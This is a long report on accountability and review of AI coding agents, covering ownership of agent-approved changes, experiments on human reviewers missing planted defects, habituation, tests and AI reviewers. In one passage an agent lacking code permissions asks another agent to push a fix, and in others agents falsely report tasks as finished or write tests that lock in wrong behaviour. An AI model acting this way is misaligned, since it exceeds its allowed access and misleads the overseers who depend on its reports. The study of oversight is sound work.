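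Outside software, Abdulhamid and colleagues found such a division of labour at one of the small businesses they studied in Kenya and Nigeria, a legal practice. A partner there said that the firm's librarian checks with the official gazette and the government printer whether Parliament has changed a law. The partner told staff to treat AI output only as a starting point and go back to the statutes. The librarian can confirm that a law is current, but a lawyer still has to judge whether the draft applies it correctly.

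In other firms, one worker often decided alone that a draft was fit to send. Twelve of the 27 interviewees were owners or founders, who have full power to reject a draft but also have a client waiting for it. The more obvious limit on the check was the worker's knowledge. A trainer in the power industry warned against using AI outside one's own field because "you cannot review it, you cannot check". A partner in a supplies business had used AI to help write a joint proposal in an area where the partner had no deep experience, and was proud of the result. The partner's confidence is poor evidence that the proposal was sound, since errors would be hard to spot without that experience.

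### Rules set by a central team

A central team can decide which kinds of work need a person's approval without examining most of the work. Anthropic, for example, ranks its code by risk and reserves human review for regulated or critical code, according to *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* by Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer. Some entire codebases have strict human approval processes. For other code, AI agents can review and merge changes.

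The system logs every automated approval with the reasons for it, and people examine a sample weighted towards the riskier ones. New AI reviewers start with a trial period in which they post comments for a person to approve, while the security team tests whether they catch malicious changes. A project team may approve its own launch if Claude rates the security risk low enough.

The security team has expertise and can tighten the rules, but people see only some of the changes that agents approve. Clinton writes that human accountability is still central to the process, but he doesn't say who answers for a change that an agent approved and no person reviewed. The log would help an investigator find out why the agent approved it, but somebody still has to be responsible for the change.

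### Changes that no person approves

The team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has published the most detailed account of how an AI company reviews code that its own agents write. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. Each change goes through automatic tests, a review by several AI agents and a separate security review. A classifier then rates the risk of the change, which determines whether no person, one person or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

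The team wants most changes to merge with at most one human involved. That human can be the author, so a change can meet this goal without any other person seeing it. The team summarises its rule on ownership as "You land it, you own it", where "land" means merge.

Anthropic's position has shifted over the year. When it launched its AI reviewer in March 2026, it wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that approving a change was "still a human call". By October, the Claude Code team's classifier could decide that a change needed no human approval. Both statements can be accurate, since the classifier waives approval and the AI reviewer does not give it, but no person has to approve the changes that the classifier exempts.

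The Claude Code team tracks incidents and reverts (changes it has to undo) to make sure that saving reviewers' time does not just create repair work. From June to September 2026, its merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. That is a good result, although the number of reverts may not have fallen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had dropped by 40%, there would have been 20% more reverts (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). A revert count also includes only mistakes that somebody has noticed, so the shop's refund error would not appear in one until a customer or an accountant found it.

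InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, and describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. A person asked to approve such a change in the morning would have more evidence than they could read. In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), the blogger paddo calls the process good but objects that every AI reviewer in it is Claude. On 51 occasions, paddo had a different model review a change that Claude had passed, and it found a serious bug 29 times. These figures come from one developer's logs, and paddo may have sought a second opinion mainly on difficult changes.

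*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built a product with code written entirely by agents. People may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents review each other's work and often merge their own. Three engineers, later seven, merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. The product grew to roughly a million lines, or about 670 per pull request. To review all of it closely, each engineer would have had to read about 2,300 lines a day, which would have left little time for other work.

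Lopopolo argues that when agents produce so much, mistakes take little effort to correct and waiting delays a lot of work, but concedes that merging with so few checks would be irresponsible in a slower project. The product was an internal test version, used mostly by OpenAI's own staff. The argument is weaker for the shop's refunds, because a quick correction doesn't recover money already paid out.

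CodeRabbit's policy on low-risk changes makes individual engineers more clearly responsible, because those who misuse the freedom to skip review can lose it. This gives them a reason to judge risk carefully. The policy works only if the company notices defects and traces them to the right engineer.

Anthropic, OpenAI and CodeRabbit sell AI coding or reviewing tools and benefit if customers believe agents need less human supervision. Their accounts are still useful because they describe specific rules that outsiders can compare with later incidents.

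### Agents without an owner

Some organisations have not decided who is responsible. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners and experts at large companies and surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance. Both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. They describe companies where employees without technical training have used simple tools to build thousands of agents, but oversight has not grown to match. Interviewees feared that an agent might keep giving itself tasks with no clear human owner to switch it off.

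Access rights also make responsibility harder to assign. An agent usually runs with the permissions of the person who created it, even when a colleague is using it. One interviewee in healthcare gave the example of an employee who can't open patients' records but can reach them through a colleague's agent. If that agent sends out something it shouldn't, responsibility could fall on the creator, whose permissions it used, or on the colleague who made the request.

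The interviewees wanted a register of agents and their owners, which would at least show whom to call. An owner with two hundred agents on the register would still have no time to check their work. Elsayed and Jones don't count the companies in this position, so their study shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Sometimes the requester is hard to identify even in a well-run company. O'Reilly tells of an Anthropic employee who had not yet dealt with a reported issue when a teammate's Claude fixed it. She learned of the fix only when her own Claude found the merged change. Clinton describes a more worrying case. An agent that investigated incidents had no permission to change code, so it sent another Claude agent a request to push a fix. Human review caught the attempt. Holding the requester responsible would not have worked, because the requester was an agent.

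### Can automation leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. In his view, we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they know enough about how it will behave and have control over it. A machine that learns from experience may act in ways that its maker did not program and its operator could not predict. Neither of them then meets the condition, and blaming the machine makes no sense. In the refund example, no person chose to split the discount equally between the coat and the scarf, and nobody could have predicted that the agent would.

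But people are often responsible for mishaps they could not have predicted in detail. The shop could not foresee this particular error, but it could easily foresee that an agent would sometimes misread a rule about money. A check before release weakens Matthias's argument further, because the reviewer can see the finished change and doesn't have to predict what the agent will do. The argument is stronger for the shop's other agent, whose refunds take effect immediately, although somebody chose to let that agent issue them without approval.

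The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was concerned about the opposite mistake, blaming a person who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operators absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control room's indicator showed the command to close it rather than its actual position. The operators took much of the blame for misunderstanding the system.

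The second developer at the shop, who approved the change without having the discount policy, is in a similar position. Blaming her would shift blame away from the managers who designed the review. Rules that make developers responsible for whatever they merge can do the same when developers can't control the volume of work. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues used an agent that another team had set up, and believed that team had probably chosen the model too. The developer could review the results but had little say in what produced them.

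An organisation can avoid a responsibility gap by deciding in advance who will answer for an AI agent's work. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens made a similar argument about military robots in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015). They proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree beforehand to answer for whatever a robot did, even if nothing else connected that person to its actions. The person would accept this burden along with the prestige of the post.

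This settles whom to ask, but it does not improve the check. If the shop gave the duty to a junior developer with forty changes to approve in a morning, it would be deliberately creating a crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The seniority in Champagne and Tonkens's proposal therefore matters a great deal in an ordinary company. A senior manager can slow the agents down, hire reviewers or insist that finance supply its policy, and can fairly be asked why they didn't. Organisations can therefore close the gap Matthias described if they give the duty to someone who controls the conditions of the check.

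### The refund change with nobody in the chain

Suppose the shop automates every step. A monitoring agent detects that some refunds are larger than the original payments and asks a coding agent to correct the rule. A third agent reviews the change. A classifier rates it as low-risk because it is a few lines long and passes its tests. The system then merges the change, which no person has requested, reviewed or approved. A month later, an accountant finds that the shop has overpaid £6 on every coat returned from an order like the one in the example.

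Several people nevertheless made decisions that let it through:

| Person | Their decision | What the shop could ask them |
|---|---|---|
| Manager who set up the monitoring agent | Let it give tasks to the coding agent | Why could it start changes to payments without telling anyone? |
| Engineer who wrote the risk rules | Let short changes to refund code count as low-risk | Why did the number of lines matter more than the money involved? |
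| Owner of the payment system | Accepted automatic merging | How many of these changes did you sample, and what did you compare them with? |
| Head of finance | Kept the discount policy in a finance document | Did anyone ask you for test cases, and did you supply them? |
| Executive who approved the arrangement | Set the budget and the pace | Who had the time and the authority to stop a bad change? |

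Each of the five could have made the equal split less likely to reach customers, though none of them chose it. When all five share responsibility, each can say that another was responsible. The shop would do better to name one of them as responsible for the check before it turns on automatic merging. The owner of the payment system is a sensible choice if she can switch automatic merging off, has time to examine a sample and gets worked examples from finance. Someone else should write the risk rules so that she isn't judging her own work, a precaution auditors call separation of duties.

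She would also need records of what each agent saw and did, which version of the risk rules applied, and who last changed them. Without these records, she could only say that the system had approved the change.

It is fair to judge her on whether she took samples, acted on what she found and objected if the conditions made a proper check impossible, but not as though she had read the faulty line and missed it. If she had asked for a day a week to examine refund changes and the executive had refused, the executive should answer for the error. If the shop had named nobody, the questions would also go to the executive, who let agents change payments without deciding who would be in charge of them.

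## Do human reviewers catch agents' mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of the mistakes that automatic checks miss, but probably fewer than they think. In the most direct experiment so far, programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects in an agent's code, and they were usually confident about the ones they missed. In open-source projects, reviewers approve more of agents' pull requests as they gain experience. Either the agents have improved or the reviewers look less closely, but the study that found the rise had no defect data to show which.

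### An experiment with planted errors

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In one task, the agent had to write a function that adds up a member's charges, refunds and cancellations. A brief listed every requirement. Participants could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Before they handed over the work, it had to pass automatic checks, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality.

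The researchers controlled the agent's output so that each participant received correct code twice, code that visibly failed the checks twice, and code with a silent defect twice. One silent-defect task had no usable result. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the other 71 (39%).

In 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager would learn very little by asking a reviewer "are you sure?" Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. However, a thoroughness rating was useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings.

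Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone to repairing the defect. But participants who fixed it spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), which is consistent with more reading and thinking.

Skill appeared to make a difference, though the groups were small. The 6 beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the 7 advanced programmers 57%. Each person had two such tasks, so the beginners fixed about 2 of 12 and the advanced programmers about 8 of 14. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect.

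Results varied even more from defect to defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the agent's billing code, which ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but only 1 of 12 fixed a timetable function that wrongly merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. A different set of six defects could therefore have given a result well above or below 39%.

Participants also improved during the session, catching 10 of 36 defects in the first three tasks and 18 of 35 in the last three. Between the two rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done, which led one participant to suspect that the tasks contained traps. Few workplaces tell reviewers within the hour what they have missed, so the first-round rate of 28% may be closer to ordinary practice. Two thirds of the code in the experiment was faulty, and ordinary reviewers may do even worse if they see fewer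 errors. But some participants made less effort because nothing was at stake, and a reviewer of real payments might take more care.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure makes people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so they are weak evidence that vigilance wears off after a single success. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in a round fixed about 39%. If the extra vigilance had simply worn off, the rate should have fallen to roughly that level, not to 9%, so chance or the particular tasks probably account for part of the drop. The researchers call the result suggestive.

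### Where the checks broke down

Most participants who missed a defect had tried to check the code. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did something beyond the required automatic checks. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| How the check ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
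| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In the billing task, testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have. Some participants asked the agent to check its own work or write the tests. This can help only if the person understands what the tests cover and omit.

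People also have trouble judging tests that a model has written. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers ten functions each. Each function came with one assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result, and participants were asked whether it was right. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and were about equally confident in both cases.

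Adding a plain-language explanation of the assertion gave no overall benefit. Poor explanations led to lower accuracy than good ones, and to higher average confidence than no explanation (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99). Older models wrote the assertions and explanations. Newer ones would presumably make fewer mistakes, but that would not make people better at spotting those that remain.

Weak tests also get into real projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software run faster, reports that most of the tests merged with such fixes also pass on the code from before the fix. A reviewer can't tell from such a test whether the fix works.

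### Does a record of the agent's steps help?

Many agents give the reviewer an action trace, a step-by-step record of what the agent did and why. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested such traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent in the studies, Magentic-UI, browses the web for a user and displays its plan, actions and screenshots.

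Participants in the first study ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

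In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed from one summary to another, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake, such as copying the wrong price.

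For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (72.9%) with the original. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting more of the right answers.

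Participants who correctly identified an error were faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds compared with 271 with the old one. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. All these differences are uncertain because the study had so few participants, and a modest gain in accuracy is still possible.

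The display may have encouraged this confidence by putting a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's own record listed as met. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand from that record, so even its false claims got ticks. A better layout makes the agent's account easier to read, but it does not give the reviewer an independent source to check it against.

### Why attention fades

Psychologists and engineers studied these problems in other automated systems long before AI agents existed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Complacency means watching a system less closely because it usually works. Habituation means responding less to something as it is repeated, as when people click through a familiar warning without reading it.

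Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents also wears down the skills needed to do it. They draw on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed people before their experiment, and one said that their own programming skills were "getting rusty" because AI wrote everything. Mitchell and colleagues base their position on a review of evidence from many fields, and do not measure how quickly people who review agents' work lose their skills.

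Approval prompts can make matters worse when they are too frequent or give too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Some reports involved both problems. The collection includes only cases where something went wrong, so it cannot show how often approval prompts prevent damage.

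Users who approve fewer individual actions aren't always paying less attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic which suggest that experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often, but also interrupt them more often. These users may have moved from approving every step to watching for signs of trouble. A count of interruptions doesn't show whether they catch more errors that way.

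### Approval rises with experience

The best-known evidence of habituation comes from GitHub. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared early and later reviews by each of 400 people who had reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents in the first seven months of 2025. Together they had written 11,429 reviews.

| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
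| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

GitHub lets reviewers comment without approving or rejecting the work, and about half of the reviews did only that, so the low approval rates do not mean that reviewers rejected most of the work. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and stayed the same for 20%.

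Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. The first is earned trust, where reviewers have learned from experience that an agent's work is usually sound and so have good reason to check it less. The second is a backlog, where reviewers have too much to read and let changes through to clear the queue. The median wait between a pull request's opening and its review grew from 3.9 hours in people's early reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, which fits a growing queue but doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. The third is habit, where reviewers approve almost automatically after a long run of changes that caused no trouble.

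Yu and colleagues favour habit, combined with a growing workload, as the explanation. Their main argument is that reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. If earned trust were the only cause, they argue, reviewers would approve more but inspect just as closely. But the number of comments depends on how much a reviewer finds wrong as well as on how hard they look. If, for example, 28% of an agent's changes were ready to merge at the start of the period and 42% at the end, a reviewer who was equally careful throughout would also approve more and comment less.

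Some simpler explanations for the rise in approval do not fit the data. Agents' pull requests did not get shorter. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Among people who reviewed pull requests from more than one agent, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Codex and Devin, which suggests that the reviewers had changed, not just one of the products. But all the main agents received updates in 2025, so they could have improved together.

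Yu and colleagues also tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the passage of time, and found that experience predicted approval better. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the comparison can only partly separate the two.

The evidence does not show what happened to the code after reviewers approved it. If the share of approved changes with defects did not rise over time, the reviewers' trust was justified. If it rose, they were approving too readily, out of habit or because of a backlog. Telling habit from backlog would also require a record of how long they spent reading. A company could test its reviewers more directly by occasionally planting errors in agents' changes and counting how many the reviewers catch.

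In a September 2026 follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang looked for signs of declining effort in the wording of review comments. They used the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews, so their finding of a small rise in approvals confirms the earlier calculation but isn't independent evidence. In 10,104 comments on particular lines of code, they measured the variety of the vocabulary, how predictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether they asked a question or called for action. None of the four measures declined with experience, and the average comment was about as long at the end as at the start.

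The follow-up also found little support for an idea from earlier work, that reviewers' language deteriorates before their decisions change. Changes in approval tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were. Individual reviewers' comments changed detectably over time, but not all in the same way. These results slightly weaken the case for habit, since people who had stopped thinking might be expected to write vaguer comments. They don't rule it out, because a reviewer who approves without reading leaves no comment to analyse.

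### What happened to the code after it was merged

The most relevant evidence on what happens after a merge comes from one software company, not from the reviewers in that study. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, but the rates at which developers reverted changes or fixed them after merging stayed flat.

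That is good evidence that quality doesn't have to collapse when people comment less. The company had also greatly expanded automated review, which may have caught errors that people missed. Both rates include only the errors that somebody noticed.

Studies of public projects give mixed results. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests needed a fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for people's, which implies about 2.8% for people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that, within 90 days, developers reverted Codex's changes at about half the human rate and Devin's at about 1.3 times the human rate, while the rates for three other agents did not differ significantly from the human rate. Neither result shows how many defects reviewers caught before the merge, and a reviewer with a harder set of changes could catch more defects and still miss more.

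A merge is not strong evidence of quality either. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran an automatic code analyser on 1,210 merged bug fixes that agents had written for Python projects. It flagged new problems, some of them severe. Most of the problems concerned code that is hard to maintain rather than code that gives wrong results, so a reviewer could have noticed some of them and reasonably let them pass.

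### Evidence that people do check

Reviewers say they are more suspicious of AI-written code than of code written by people. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about both. Of these, 61% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes, and 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts about it, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

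People may not do what they say they do. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. Developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex.

Records of actual reviews give some support to the survey. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code. The reviewers may have looked more closely, or the code may just have needed more correction. Agarwal and colleagues also found that, in the GitHub records they counted, the share of agents' merged work with no human review fell sharply between mid-2025 and early 2026.

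#### Human checkpoints in AI-assisted research

The strongest experimental result in favour of human checks comes from social science. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, June 2026) compared two ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to carry out research projects, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. In the first, AI agents did everything, including writing the code to prepare the data and calculate the results. In the second, a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish. The second version also used fixed code for data preparation and calculations.

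The main experiment tested one version with human checkpoints and one without, running each 25 times on each of four datasets, for 200 complete runs. Three economists or quantitative social scientists with doctorates judged every run by majority vote, without being told which version had produced it. They looked at whether the data could answer the question, whether the causal reasoning was credible, and whether the text matched the results. They failed 72 of the 100 runs without human checkpoints and 16 of the 100 with them.

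The researchers counted a run as a success if the person recognised a serious flaw and refused to publish. That makes sense for a check meant to stop bad work before release, but it means that the 84 runs not counted as failures did not all produce sound papers. The causal reasoning failed the judges' standard in 35 runs with checkpoints, more than twice the number counted as failures. At least 19 runs therefore had a serious weakness but were not counted as failures, presumably because the person had withheld the papers. Including those runs would raise the failure rate with checkpoints to at least 35%, still about half the rate without them. A refusal to publish could also have told the judges which version they were looking at.

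The fixed code deserves some of the credit too. Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 projects to separate the two changes, with 20 runs in each group:

| | With human checkpoints | Without human checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and calculations | 4 of 20 failed | 7 of 20 failed |
| Code written by the model | 9 of 20 failed | 14 of 20 failed |

Runs with human checkpoints failed less often in both rows. In total, 13 of 40 runs failed with checkpoints and 21 of 40 without. This is encouraging, but a difference of eight runs could be due to chance. The researchers did not record how long people spent at each checkpoint or whether different people would have made the same decisions.

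One run shows how a checkpoint can work. The AI proposed comparing rural residents with people in cities to measure whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation. This method assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the scheme. Fixed code automatically ran a standard test of that assumption, so the AI neither wrote the result nor could adjust it. The test showed that the trends had already differed before the scheme began. The AI's early drafts played this down, but later rounds of review brought it out, and the person in charge refused to publish because of the test result.

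### When human review works

Reviewers need enough time to do more than confirm that the code runs. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, successfully checking a single short function took almost 11 minutes, and most real changes are longer. No one in these studies randomly gave some reviewers more time than others, so nobody knows how many more errors reviewers would catch with an extra five minutes. But a company that doubles the number of changes per reviewer can hardly expect reviewers to be as careful as before, unless it decides which changes need less attention.

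Reviewers also need to know the subject well enough to predict where the work could fail. Advanced programmers did better than beginners, but frequent users of agents did no better than other people. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals by one person. Those are reasonable precautions against habit, though untested here, and rotation could weaken review if it replaces someone who knows the payment code with someone who does not. Reviewers may need to write some of the code themselves to stay in practice.

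A clear requirement gives the reviewer something to compare the work with, but participants in the experiment had a complete brief and still missed most of the silent defects. The second developer at the online shop did not have the discount policy. In the aquarium task, the price depended on the day of the visit and on whether the family lived in Washington state, which the request did not mention. Three people noticed that prices varied by day, and they disagreed about which price to use. A reviewer cannot settle such a question by reading the agent's work more closely, so someone has to decide it first.

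Finally, the reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the agent, because the agent's summary, list of steps and tests can all repeat the same misunderstanding. The most useful evidence in these studies was a case whose right answer the reviewer already knew, such as a charge and an equal refund that must add up to zero. Worked examples from finance would provide such cases for the shop's refunds.

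## Can tests, proofs or another AI do the checking?

Much of the checking can be automated, and for some properties automatic checks are more reliable than any human reader, but somebody still has to decide what counts as correct. Tests show that an agent's output is right in the cases somebody thought to test. A proof covers every case, but only for the property somebody specified. AI reviewers can work without a written standard and find real defects, though the published figures don't show what share they miss.

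### Tests

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. If the shop's finance team had supplied the case of the coat returned alone, with an expected refund of £64, the agent's rule would have failed the test at once. The test would also catch any later change that brought the error back. A pass shows that the code handles that one input correctly, provided the expected result is right, and suggests that similar inputs will work too.

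Whoever writes a test's expected result decides what counts as correct, and the agent often writes it. Microsoft tried GitHub's Copilot agent for ten months on the .NET runtime, which runs .NET programs. According to a summary by daily.dev, tests made up 65.7% of the lines the agent added, and one difficulty was that such tests may treat incorrect behaviour as correct, as happened in the refund example.

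Tests are still much better evidence than an agent's claim that it has finished. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model handed in work every time but had solved the task in only 44% of its runs, according to an external check.

### Testing the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects mistakes. A tool makes many copies of the program, puts one small deliberate fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. If any test fails on a copy, the tests have detected that fault. If they all pass, the developer has found a kind of mistake that the tests miss.

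The shop's old tests covered only full returns and orders without a discount. Suppose one altered copy takes the whole £20 discount off the first item in the order. A full return then refunds £60 for the coat and £20 for the scarf, which adds up to the correct £80, so the tests pass. The developer learns that no test checks a partial return from a discounted order, which is the case the agent got wrong.

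Once the agent adds its own test, that warning disappears. The new test expects £70 for the coat, so it fails on the altered copy of the code, and the tool counts the fault as detected. The test would also fail on a copy that followed the finance team's policy, because that copy would refund £64. Mutation testing doesn't check whether the expected results are correct, so it can give a high score to tests that enforce the wrong rule.

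A similar check that takes less work is to run a new test on the code from before the fix, where it should fail. Most of the tests that *Merged, Not Measured* examined would not have passed this check.

### The case for not reading the code

Robert C. Martin wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known guide to writing readable code. On 23 July 2026 he announced that he no longer read any of the code his agents wrote, because not reading it was the only way to benefit from their speed. He relied instead on a long list of constraints, including tests of small parts of the code, tests written as near-English scenarios, mutation testing, and measures of how much of the code the tests run. He had very high confidence in code that had "run the gauntlet" of these checks. Seemann (2026) notes in *Releasing AI-generated software* that by October Martin had scaled back his use of them, and adds that opinions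 on how to work with AI models now change within months.

Seemann, a programmer who writes about software design, takes seriously the idea of relying on tests instead of reading the code. His first reaction was to ask how anyone could know that unread code was correct, but he dismissed this as knee-jerk because reading code never guaranteed that either. In his view, software engineering consists of making predictions about a program that could turn out false and checking them quickly, which tests can do without anyone reading the code. He compares this to self-driving cars, which only have to do better than people. He doesn't claim that agents already do better, but he sees no inherent barrier.

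He also says the main weakness is missing tests, which leave part of the program's behaviour undefined in ways the team may not realise. Some errors will therefore reach customers, and Seemann separates those that a company can put right from those it can't. His examples of errors that can be put right include a wrongly applied discount in an online shop, since the shop can compensate the customer. The shop in our example can do that only if it discovers the error.

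Seemann expects courts to hold whoever signed off on a release responsible, even if nobody read the code. He also expects people to take that risk, as drivers do when they use Tesla's self-driving software in Denmark, where the authorities approved it on condition that the driver remains responsible.

#### How Bun's developers checked a million new lines

The best-documented example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate 535,496 lines of its code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work took 11 days and added about a million lines. He would have had to read about 92,000 lines a day to check every added line before the merge.

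Rust's compiler, which turns the source code into a working program, did some of the checking. It rejects several kinds of memory error that had caused problems in Bun for years, except in sections that programmers mark as unsafe, which now hold about 4% of the Rust code. AI reviewers did more of the checking. For each piece of work, one Claude wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw the changed lines but none of the author's reasoning, and they were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they found that code which had compiled and looked plausible would release a piece of memory while another part of the program was still using it, then release it again.

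The strongest check was Bun's existing test suite. Its tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On Linux, more than 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the new version after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with none deleted or skipped. He had also checked that the tests were actually running, examined whether the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, and compared a lot of the new code with the old by hand. Bun therefore shows that a developer can responsibly merge far more code than anyone could read, but it isn't an example of Martin's policy of reading none.

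Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation and broke after it, all since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one, a command was inside a check that Zig always runs but Rust removes from the finished product. Removing the check also removed the command, so a feature for web developers stopped working in some projects, although it still worked in the version Bun's developers use for debugging. A reviewer who compared the two lines side by side could easily have missed the problem.

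Nineteen regressions is a small number for a million lines of code, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. But the count includes only the regressions people noticed. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. Still, the Rust version is in real use. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on it since 17 June, and Willison (2026), an independent developer, found signs of it in his own copy of Claude Code.

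Rewrites suit this approach unusually well because the correct output is whatever the old program produces. The refund change had no such reference because the developer wanted new behaviour, and running the old code would have shown only what the shop wanted to stop doing.

### Another AI as reviewer

An AI reviewer receives the changed lines, and often the surrounding code, and comments on what looks wrong. Nearly half of respondents in LeadDev's survey said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote.

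The refund error is a logic bug, meaning the program runs normally but breaks a rule it was supposed to follow. Such bugs rarely cause the crashes that automatic tools look for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. This is encouraging for companies that can't build an elaborate review system.

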